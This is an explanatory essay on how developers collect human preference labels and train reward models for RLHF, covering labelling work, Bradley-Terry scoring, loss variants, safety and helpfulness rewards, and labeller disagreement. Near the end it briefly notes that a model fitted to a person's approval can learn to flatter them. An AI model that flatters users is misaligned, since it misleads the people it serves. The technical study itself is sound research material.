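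The dataset is also evidence that stale labels can remain useful. None of the 17 models came from Meta's Llama family, yet a reward model trained on the English labels raised Llama 3.3's score from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult prompts. Fresh labels on Llama's own responses might have worked better, but the experiment didn't include that comparison.

### From crowd work to professional work

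By 2025, developers were buying difficult tasks, ideal answers and grading rubrics written by professionals, as well as comparisons. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 feature, attributes most recent improvements in AI to training techniques that use smaller datasets made by experts. It roughly estimates that developers spent more than $10 billion on data that year, with about five companies accounting for nearly all of it. The estimate comes from investors and industry insiders because there are no good statistics.

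Advertised pay can be very high. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found civil rights attorneys being offered that rate. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, argues that developers need rubrics more than raw text, and in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* he discusses why the company pays poets $150 an hour. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each a day, less than the poets' hourly rate, though the average doesn't show how long anyone worked.

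Some labeling work still goes to generalists. The science writer John Horgan recounts in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026) that Mercor invited him in November 2026 to join a network of "generalists" who write prompts and reference answers and grade reasoning. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

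Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of data workers for The Verge. Longreads sums up the work they described as "low-paying, precarious, exploitative". Some had enjoyed their first projects, and a few earned well, including a playwright who made $10,000 a month. But projects often stopped without warning. In November 2025 Mercor ended a video-tagging job for Meta that paid about 5,000 people $21 an hour. It then invited them to a new project, which workers found was the same job at $16 an hour.

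Workers also described software that tracked their activity to the second and could lead to deductions for time it classed as unproductive. Some worked unpaid to meet their targets. After the time limit for writing a difficult task fell from eight hours to three and a half, one worker turned the software off and got help from chatbots. Buyers were paying for human expertise, so this kind of pressure can also damage the data.

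Vendors say they need monitoring to record hours and stop workers from using AI. Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that the jobs are contract work that can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Part of the instability arises because developers often pause a project while they test whether a batch of data improves the model, then change the instructions or cancel the rest.

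Other evidence points to low and uncertain incomes. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, workers in five countries said that the platform Outlier mostly didn't pay them for training and meetings. A language specialist in Portugal estimated that they earned roughly the minimum wage. Futurism cites a study in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year, and nearly a quarter had relied on public assistance. Neither source shows how common these problems are among the professionals who earn the highest rates.

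Some of these disputes have reached the courts. Workers filed three class actions against Mercor within six months, accusing it of treating them as independent contractors while controlling them like employees. Scale AI and Surge AI have faced similar suits, and Scale AI moved to settle. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reports that the labelling company Sama is closing and selling its assets.

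### What developers publish

Workers often don't know which company will use their labels. Vendors give projects code names, and confidentiality agreements forbid workers to name a client or describe a task in detail. The default terms of many contracts also bar buyers from releasing the data.

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents on six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Developers mostly explained the form of feedback they collected and how they used it in training. They published much less about how they chose and trained labellers, how labellers' backgrounds might affect the data, how they selected prompts and which labels they removed. Chalkidis found recent documents especially opaque.

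As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data together with their collection methods. New teams therefore have few examples to learn from, and many use model-generated labels instead of human ones.

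## Turning comparisons into a score: the standard reward model

InstructGPT's reward model was scalar, meaning that it gave each response a single number. Developers usually train scalar reward models with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The formula works much like a chess rating. A chess federation estimates a player's strength, which nobody can observe directly, from wins and losses, and can then predict games between players who have never met.

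### From hidden strengths to a training loss

The Bradley-Terry model assigns every item a hidden strength, which is a positive number. When A is compared with B, A's chance of winning is its share of their combined strength. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins 75% of the time.

A neural network can output negative numbers, so reward models use scores instead of strengths. If A's score is a, its strength is eᵃ, where e is about 2.718. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by eᵃ shows that only the gap between the two scores matters:

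P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)) = σ(a − b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any gap between two scores into a probability. Suppose a reward model gives two drafts of the email to the landlord scores of 1.2 and 0.4. Their strengths are 3.32 and 1.49, so the first draft wins with probability 3.32/4.81, or 0.69. Applying σ to the gap of 0.8 gives the same answer.

Training runs this calculation backwards. The developer has the labels and looks for the scores that would have made those labels most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which scores are best. Training software minimises its target, so the last step is to reverse the sign. For each pair, this gives:

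loss = −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response)

If the labeller chose the first draft, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the labeller chose the second, which the reward model gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17. Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling* that some papers write the loss as log(1 + e^(rejected − chosen)), which is the same quantity. It is also the standard loss for a two-class classifier, which here predicts which response won.

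### How one label moves the scores

The gradient of the loss pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down by the same amount, which is 1 minus the probability the reward model gave to the label. The correction is therefore large when the model was confident and wrong, and almost zero when it was confident and right. The last two columns below show what would happen if training changed the scores directly by this full amount.

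| Labeller's choice | Predicted probability | Loss | Push | New score of first draft | New score of second draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 1.51 | 0.09 |
| Second draft | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 1.09 |

In the second row, one surprising label reverses the order of the drafts. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes the network's weights instead of changing the scores directly, so a label on one email also shifts the scores of similar emails.

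These pushes explain how labels that record only a winner can produce graded scores. Suppose many labellers compare the two drafts and 69% choose the first. Their labels widen the gap with a total push proportional to 0.69 × 0.31, and the other labels narrow it with a push proportional to 0.31 × 0.69. The two pushes cancel, so the gap stays at 0.8. If every labeller chose the first draft, there would be no opposing push, and the gap would keep growing as long as training continued.

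### What a score means

The gap between two responses' scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other, but a single score means nothing by itself. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap unchanged, so the prediction and the loss stay the same too. The data therefore identify the scores only up to an added constant, which statisticians fix by convention. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores of all the compared items sum to zero, because this minimises the total variance of the estimates. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores of InstructGPT's reward model so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

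With language models, both responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose two poems written for another prompt score 0.3 and −0.5. Adding 5 to both scores changes no prediction about any labelled pair, but it puts both poems above both emails. The labels therefore can't show whether a poem that scores 0.9 is better or worse than an email that scores 1.2. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that comparisons between scores are meaningful only where similar training comparisons connect the items. If labellers compare programs only with other programs, the data don't connect scores for code to scores for anything else.

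Scores from different prompts can still carry some information, because one network produces them all and can't easily add an arbitrary constant for each prompt. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked people to rate responses on a seven-point scale and found that average reward scores rose with the ratings. Meta concluded that it could use the score to judge a single response without comparing it to another. But Meta observed this in only one set of reward models, and the loss doesn't guarantee it.

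Labellers could connect the scales by comparing responses to different prompts. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue that the mathematics doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, labellers would make fewer mistakes this way, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. But they assume that people can judge an email and a poem on a single scale, which is the main difficulty.

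The gap also measures how reliably people prefer one response, which is different from how much better it is. If two emails are identical except that one misspells the landlord's name, almost everyone will choose the correct one, so the gap will be large even though the mistake barely matters.

Sun and colleagues point out that a developer who only wants the best of several responses needs scores that rank them correctly, and the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter. They propose a simpler reward model for this, an ordinary classifier that labels each response separately as a winner or a loser. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps usually does matter, because training averages rewards and weighs them against the KL penalty.

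### Assumptions behind the formula

In his slides for *Lecture 2*, Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Sun and colleagues set out what has to be true for it to hold:

- Each response has one fixed quality, given its prompt.
- Each labeller adds a personal bias to the quality of each response and chooses the higher total.
- Across labellers, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution.

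The third assumption is mostly a convenience. Using a normal distribution instead gives similar predictions, and the result is a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. The assumption of one fixed quality has larger consequences, because all disagreement then counts as noise. Some developers relax it with soft labels, which record the share of people who chose each response, or with reward models that predict a spread of scores.

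Comparisons are also much scarcer than in the formula's original uses. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on users' votes. It had compared 130 models in 1.7 million matches, or more than 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate its strength separately. A reward model gets around this by using the text of each response to predict its score, so a comparison involving one polite, complete email also affects the scores of similar emails. Sun and colleagues prove that the predicted differences in reward between responses approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided the true reward varies smoothly with the features the network receives. The proof gives little assurance that predictions will be accurate for responses unlike any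 in the training data.

### When preferences form a cycle

If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. Real preferences don't always behave this way, even when each person is consistent. Suppose three labellers rank three drafts:

- The first labeller's order is A, B, C.
- The second labeller's order is B, C, A.
- The third labeller's order is C, A, B.

Two of the three labellers prefer draft A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three drafts the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance of either draft winning each pair, when the preferred draft actually wins 67% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that the same effect can make a language model's choices look incoherent. A model may follow different consistent orderings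 in different samples, and pooling the samples can create cycles. This matters for developers who use models as labellers.

Policies can beat each other in a cycle even if every response has a fixed quality. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with nine outcomes, numbered 1 to 9, where the higher number always wins. One policy produces 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, a second produces 1, 6 or 8, and a third produces 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. All three have an average outcome of 5, so a reward equal to the outcome's number would give them the same average reward.

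*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test of whether a set of preferences fits the Bradley-Terry model. It uses log odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds equal the gap between two scores, so the gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A must sum to zero. With the three labellers, each step has log odds of log 2, or 0.69, and the sum is 2.08, so the model can't fit their preferences exactly.

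Preferences can also fail the test without forming a cycle. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the score gap in each pair is 1. The gap between A and C is then 2, so the model predicts that 88% will prefer A to C. If the true figure is 73%, the majority preferences still form a consistent order, but the scores can't match all three percentages. A reward learned from preferences that pass the test may still be a poor one. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* notes that an unreflective preference for familiar formats or concise answers can fit a Bradley-Terry score perfectly.

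The formula's weakness is that it has few adjustable numbers. As *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) explains, n items have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, but the model has only n − 1 free scores. For ten responses, that is 45 probabilities and 9 scores. The restriction also means the model needs fewer comparisons, since it can predict pairs that nobody has compared.

General preference models don't require preferences to fit a single ranking, because they score pairs of responses instead of single responses. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), the model turns each response into a list of numbers, and a fixed calculation combines two lists into a score for the pair. Swapping the responses reverses the score's sign. In the simplest case, each response is an arrow of length 1 on a flat surface, and the pair's score is the sine of the angle from one arrow to the other.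 If A, B and C point in directions a third of a turn apart, A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, each with a score of 0.87. The logistic function converts that score into a 70% chance of winning. With long enough lists, the method can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates the part of the preferences that fits a ranking from the part that is cyclic.

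Without a single score, a developer also needs another way to train the policy. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes one called Nash learning, which first trains a model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then looks for a policy that does as well as possible against the strongest opposing policy. In a perfectly balanced cycle of preferences among A, B and C, that policy would produce each response equally often. The paper's own method starts from one response and repeatedly samples another, favouring responses that people prefer to the current one.

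Standard datasets reveal little about how often any of this is needed. Finding a cycle takes at least three responses to the same prompt and a separate judgement on each pair. Most datasets have only two responses per prompt, and a labeller who ranks several responses has to put them in a consistent order, which rules out cycles.

### Building and training the reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. An ordinary language model turns each token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and its last layer converts that list into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, a developer replaces this layer with a linear layer that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and sums the results into one score. The new layer uses the last token's hidden state because a left-to-right model has processed the whole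 response only at that point.

The training program repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of preference pairs. Join each prompt to its chosen response, and separately to its rejected response.
2. Run both texts through the same network.
3. Find the last real token of each text, ignoring any padding added to make the texts equally long.
4. Pass the hidden state at that token through the linear layer to get one score per text.
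5. Subtract each rejected score from the chosen score, calculate the loss for each pair and average over the batch.
6. Adjust the weights of the language model and the new layer to reduce the average loss, then move on to the next batch.

Developers usually stop after one pass over the data. Ouyang and colleagues found that further passes quickly worsened predictions on unseen comparisons, while changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, made little difference. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every version of InstructGPT, including the 175-billion-parameter one. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and running it took much more compute.

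Meta trained its reward models starting from versions of the chat model, so that both would have the same knowledge. If either model lacked facts that the other had learned, the reward model might favour invented information.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model learns the tastes of particular people. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the labellers left out. They matched labellers' choices almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another.

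### Changes to the loss

Researchers have proposed many changes to the standard loss. Lambert concludes that none of them has become a settled best practice.

Meta's change used the strength of each preference. For Llama 2, labellers marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta subtracted a margin from the gap before calculating the loss:

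loss = −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response − margin)

With a margin of 1 for a significantly better response, the gap of 0.8 between the two emails is no longer enough. The loss rises from 0.37 to 0.80, and the push on each score rises from 0.31 to 0.55. Meta tried two sets of margins on its helpfulness data. The figures show how often the reward model picked the labeller's choice:

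| Margins, from strongest to weakest preference | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The average improved by only half a point. The margins also pushed scores towards two extremes, which could disrupt reinforcement learning, since it can be sensitive to the distribution of rewards. With a margin, the gap between two scores also no longer translates directly into a probability. Meta dropped the margin a year later, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that its benefit shrank as the data grew. For extra information, Meta instead had labellers improve the chosen response for some prompts, which gave a ranking of edited over chosen over rejected.

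Rankings can cause overfitting because the same response appears in many pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from their rankings together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, since it trained on each response up to eight times. They solved this by putting every pair from a prompt in the same batch and averaging their losses. A prompt with nine responses, which has 36 pairs, then counts as much as a prompt with four responses, which has six. This also saves computing, because the network scores each of the nine responses once and reuses the scores for all 36 pairs. The change has lasted better than the margin, and Lambert describes it as typical practice when prompts have several comparisons.

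The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices instead of a set of pairs. The labeller picks the best response from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, a response's chance of being picked is its share of the remaining strength. Suppose a third email has a score of 0, and therefore a strength of 1. The probability of ranking the three emails in order of their scores is:

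3.32/(3.32 + 1.49 + 1) × 1.49/(1.49 + 1) = 0.57 × 0.60 = 0.34

The loss is −log 0.34, or 1.07. With only two responses, the calculation reduces to Bradley-Terry. The developers of Starling, an early open chat model trained with RLHF, used a loss of this kind, but most other developers still train on pairs. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared several loss functions and found that the plain Bradley-Terry loss gave the best balance across chat, safety and reasoning.

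### Separate scores for separate qualities

A labeller may choose one email over another because it is more polite, more accurate or less likely to cause legal trouble, but the label doesn't record the reason. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, tested ten language models as reward models on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. None reached 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers added four features (the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt), the best result rose to 0.84. But better prediction doesn't necessarily mean a better reward. If labellers favour long answers, a reward model given the length can predict their choices more accurately and pass the same bias on to the policy.

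Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. For example, a detailed answer to a dangerous request might be helpful but unsafe. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety test, the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%.

Reinforcement learning still needs one number, so Meta used a rule to choose between the two scores. If Meta had tagged the prompt as risky, or the safety score fell below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward was the safety score. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score. A response with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.05 for safety would therefore receive a low reward. On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses below the cutoff were unsafe, but the cutoff caught only 55% of all unsafe responses.

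A cutoff needs scores with an absolute meaning, which comparisons alone don't provide. Meta added a second term to its safety reward model's loss to train the model to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. At a cutoff of 0.5, the added term raised the share of unsafe responses the model caught from 73.0% to 90.4%.

A more flexible approach gives each quality a weight that depends on the prompt. Suppose a response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. With weights of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, which suit a request about holiday plans, the total is 0.83. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, which suit a question about drug doses, the total is 0.41. The weights are judgements about what matters, so someone has to choose them or a model has to learn them.

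Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, trained a reward model to infer such weights from the prompt, infer features describing the response, and calculate the reward from both. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, it scored 85.4% in the safety category, compared with 76.7% for a standard reward model. The gains in the other three categories were between one and three points. GPT-4 supplied the training labels, including separate scores for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how people weigh these qualities. Removing the part of the loss that tied the weights to those four qualities barely changed accuracy. That part mainly made the weights easier to interpret.

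## When labellers disagree

The Bradley-Terry model treats all disagreement as noise around one fixed quality. But when two labellers prefer different emails to the landlord, there are at least three possible reasons:

- One of them made a mistake, such as overlooking a wrong date.
- The prompt was ambiguous. The tenant might want a repair or a rent reduction, and each draft asks for one of them.
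- The labellers want different things. One likes a friendly tone and the other a firm one.

Developers can outvote or discard mistaken labels, rewrite ambiguous prompts, and keep both views when people want different things. Each remedy does harm when the disagreement has a different cause. A majority vote removes considered minority views along with careless labels. If developers keep every view, they keep the careless labels too, and a model fitted to one person will learn that person's mistakes as preferences. Stricter instructions can resolve an ambiguity, but when labellers hold different values, the instructions replace those values with the values of whoever wrote them.

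### How much disagreement is error

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for causes in two public datasets in which several people had judged each pair. They counted a pair as divided if labellers chose different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. That described 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of divided pairs and noted every cause they could see, so one pair can count in several rows. The table gives the main causes:

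| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste. Their classification of the causes involves some guesswork, since agreement between the researchers had a kappa of just under 0.6. A labeller who chose the shorter answer may also have skimmed the longer one. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read the responses, found no link between reading less of a response and disagreeing more.

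Asking the same person again is a more direct way to check whether a disagreement is lasting. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the difficulty of an item, lasting differences between labellers, and momentary lapses. If one labeller chooses the friendly email on both Monday and Friday while another chooses the firm one both times, the difference between them is lasting. If one of them switches, that person may have been tired or distracted.

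Switching can also mean that the person never had a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. In their analysis, removing the least consistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The verdicts therefore depend heavily on whose labels a developer keeps, though the filtered verdicts aren't necessarily better.

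Asking a labeller the same question twice doesn't reveal whether labellers interpret the instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and both can answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues would fix the instructions in that case. Training a personal reward model for each labeller would preserve the misunderstanding.

### Estimated noise in public datasets

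Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated how many labels in five public datasets are wrong:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
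| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The noise-rate estimates come from Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with a trained model's prediction and flags labels to which the model gives a low probability. The noise rate is the share of samples flagged. Nobody checked the flagged labels by hand for mistakes. If 70% of labellers prefer firm emails, a model will learn to predict that preference, and Cleanlab can flag the honest choices of the other 30% as errors.

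Labellers judged half of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, on helpfulness and half on harmlessness (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023, *Distributional Preference Learning*). This can make the data look noisy even if every labeller follows the instructions perfectly, because a refusal can lose under one instruction and win under the other. Pan and colleagues also model responses one at a time, whereas HH-RLHF records only which of two responses won. If losing responses count as bad, a good response that lost to a better one will look mislabelled.

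GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, so the dataset's low rate of 6% suggests that one model's scores are fairly predictable. It is little evidence of whether people would agree with those scores.

Pan and colleagues also built a training method that ignores the labels that fit worst with those of similar examples. The share it ignores equals the estimated noise rate. They tested it by flipping 20% of the training labels and measuring the squared error on unaltered test labels. The error was 0.063 on HelpSteer, against 0.083 for ordinary training, and 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF, against 0.089. But the researchers flipped these labels themselves, so the test doesn't show how the method treats labels that reflect a minority view. On HH-RLHF, the same rule would ignore 39% of the data.

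Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) treat disagreement in a similar way in *Aligning Human Sense*, a video-generation project. They trained a scoring model on clips whose four raters almost agreed, then replaced the ratings of all the other clips with that model's scores. Generated videos improved slightly on average across seven automatic measures. However, the new scores hide any disagreement that came from differences in taste.

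### What a majority vote discards

Suppose seven of ten people prefer email A to email B. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 70% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. A developer can train towards that gap with a soft label, which records the share of votes:

loss = −0.7 log σ(gap) − 0.3 log σ(−gap)

When ten people split seven to three on a pair, a majority vote replaces the proportions 0.7 and 0.3 with 1 and 0. The resulting hard label is identical to the one for a pair on which all ten agreed.

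| Score gap | Predicted share for A | Loss with hard label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 1.51 |

The soft-label loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85 and rises on either side. The hard-label loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the model towards certainty about a question on which three people in ten disagreed. In practice, similar pairs with the opposite majority limit the gap somewhat.

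Zhang and colleagues found this overconfidence in trained models. On HelpSteer2, a reward model trained on combined ratings scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when labellers agreed and 1.22 points apart when they were divided. Training on every individual label didn't solve the problem.

Soft labels are also ambiguous. A score gap of 0.85 could mean either that most people find A slightly better or that seven people love A and three hate it. The standard reward model gives each response only one score, so it can represent disagreement only by moving the two scores closer together.

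### Predicting a spread as well as a mean

A variance-aware reward model gives each response a mean score r and a standard deviation s, which measures how much people's judgements of it vary. The chance that A beats B is:

P(A beats B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8, the denominator is 1 and A wins 84% of the time. Doubling all four numbers still gives 84%, so a developer can't determine the size of the spread from comparisons alone, however many labels they collect.

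*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this with two fixed quality thresholds, called anchors, which we can call "acceptable", at 0, and "excellent", at 1. Suppose 84% of judgements put one email above "acceptable" and 50% put it above "excellent". Only a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 fit both figures. If another email also has 50% above "excellent" but only 69% above "acceptable", its mean is still 1 but its standard deviation is 2, so people disagree more about it.

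Fang and colleagues compared four kinds of reward model built on the same 3-billion-parameter language model. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench, with a range for three sources of anchor labels:

| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| One score, majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| One score, soft labels | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Mean and spread, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% |
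| Mean and spread, with anchors | 78.4–82.1% | 79.9–83.8% |

Predicting a spread helped little without anchors. Adding anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench, but on a second test, PPE-P, at least two of the three anchored models trained on MultiPref did worse than the plain soft-label model. During reinforcement learning, the anchored models kept giving useful rewards, while training against the majority-label model or the model with an unanchored spread soon made the policy worse.

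The anchor labels came from another reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges, and the other methods in the comparison didn't receive them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra information about quality in these labels. Another model scored the policies, so the experiment doesn't show whether a divided public would be happier with the results.

A predicted spread can help a developer find pairs of responses that labellers disagree on. Zhang and colleagues' version distinguished these from high-agreement pairs better than standard reward models did, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the spread for safety, training a reward model on all of HH-RLHF and giving each response a score from near the bottom of its predicted range. This penalises responses that are helpful by one standard and harmful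 by another. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, the model scored the harmful response higher 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a standard reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

Scoring near the bottom of the range works well when disagreement signals danger. With poems, it would favour a bland one over one that some readers love and others dislike. A mean and a spread also can't distinguish two opposed camps from a wide range of mild opinions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) addresses this by predicting a probability for every possible rating, so the distribution can have a separate peak for each camp.

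### One score for a divided population

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Some responses mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes, and give each response an invented value for each group:

| Response | Value to low-income students (20%) | Value to other students (80%) | Average value | Share of votes |
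|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 10 | 0 | 2 | 20% |
| Leaves it out | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 80% |

Mentioning the grant has the higher average value, but the reward model receives only the votes. It scores leaving the grant out ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher than mentioning it. If the grant were worth 1,000 to the low-income students instead of 10, the votes and the scores would be the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when labellers compare every pair of responses equally often, a flexible enough model trained with the standard loss ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is its average chance of beating the alternatives. With two responses, this gives the same ranking as a majority vote.

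With three or more options, pooling labellers' comparisons can favour a compromise that nobody much wants. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups judging summaries. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second group reverses these values, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Across the groups, the long and short summaries each average 1.33, and the medium one averages 1. Yet if each group chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons against either alternative, so it ranks first.

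The Borda count also depends on which alternatives labellers see. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, the top two responses swap places when a third response's share of the data rises from 2% to 4%. The effect persists even with unlimited data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value when opinions vary in the same way around every response. Otherwise, no method can reliably recover the average from anonymous comparisons, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly the labeller prefers the chosen response.

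Strong preferences may not always deserve more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count limits those people's influence, but it also lets labellers gain by labelling dishonestly. A labeller who likes firm emails best and neutral ones second can make firm emails more likely to rank first by marking neutral emails as worse than rude ones.

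### One standard or many

Developers can train a separate reward model for each person. A personalised model could learn that one student needs grant information and another doesn't. This approach requires enough labels from each person, and Shirali and colleagues note that all the models have to be trained and stored. Developers can reduce this work by learning a few typical sets of preferences and describing each person as a mixture of them. They still have to recognise the user, and a model fitted to someone's approval can learn to flatter them.

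Group-specific models need fewer labels per person, but someone has to define the groups, and people within a group may disagree. If nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, an algorithm can look for patterns in the labels. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that this requires preferences over three responses instead of two. A ranking of three responses shows which preferences go together in the same person, which a 70 to 30 vote on a single pair doesn't show.

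A developer who has a separate model for each group must still combine them to get one policy. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. Many policies can meet that test, so someone has to choose among them.

An explicit voting rule makes it visible how disagreements are settled. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, starts from the classical proofs that no perfect rule exists. One option is to maximise the satisfaction of the worst-off group, but comparisons determine each group's scores only up to an added constant, so they don't show which group is worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem. However, the gap between a group's scores for two answers doesn't show how much the choice between them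 matters to its members, which makes averaging difficult too.

The case for one shared standard is strongest on facts and safety. A user's preference doesn't make a false statement true, and dangerous instructions can harm people outside the conversation. A shared standard is also easier to inspect, and it works when the system knows nothing about the user.

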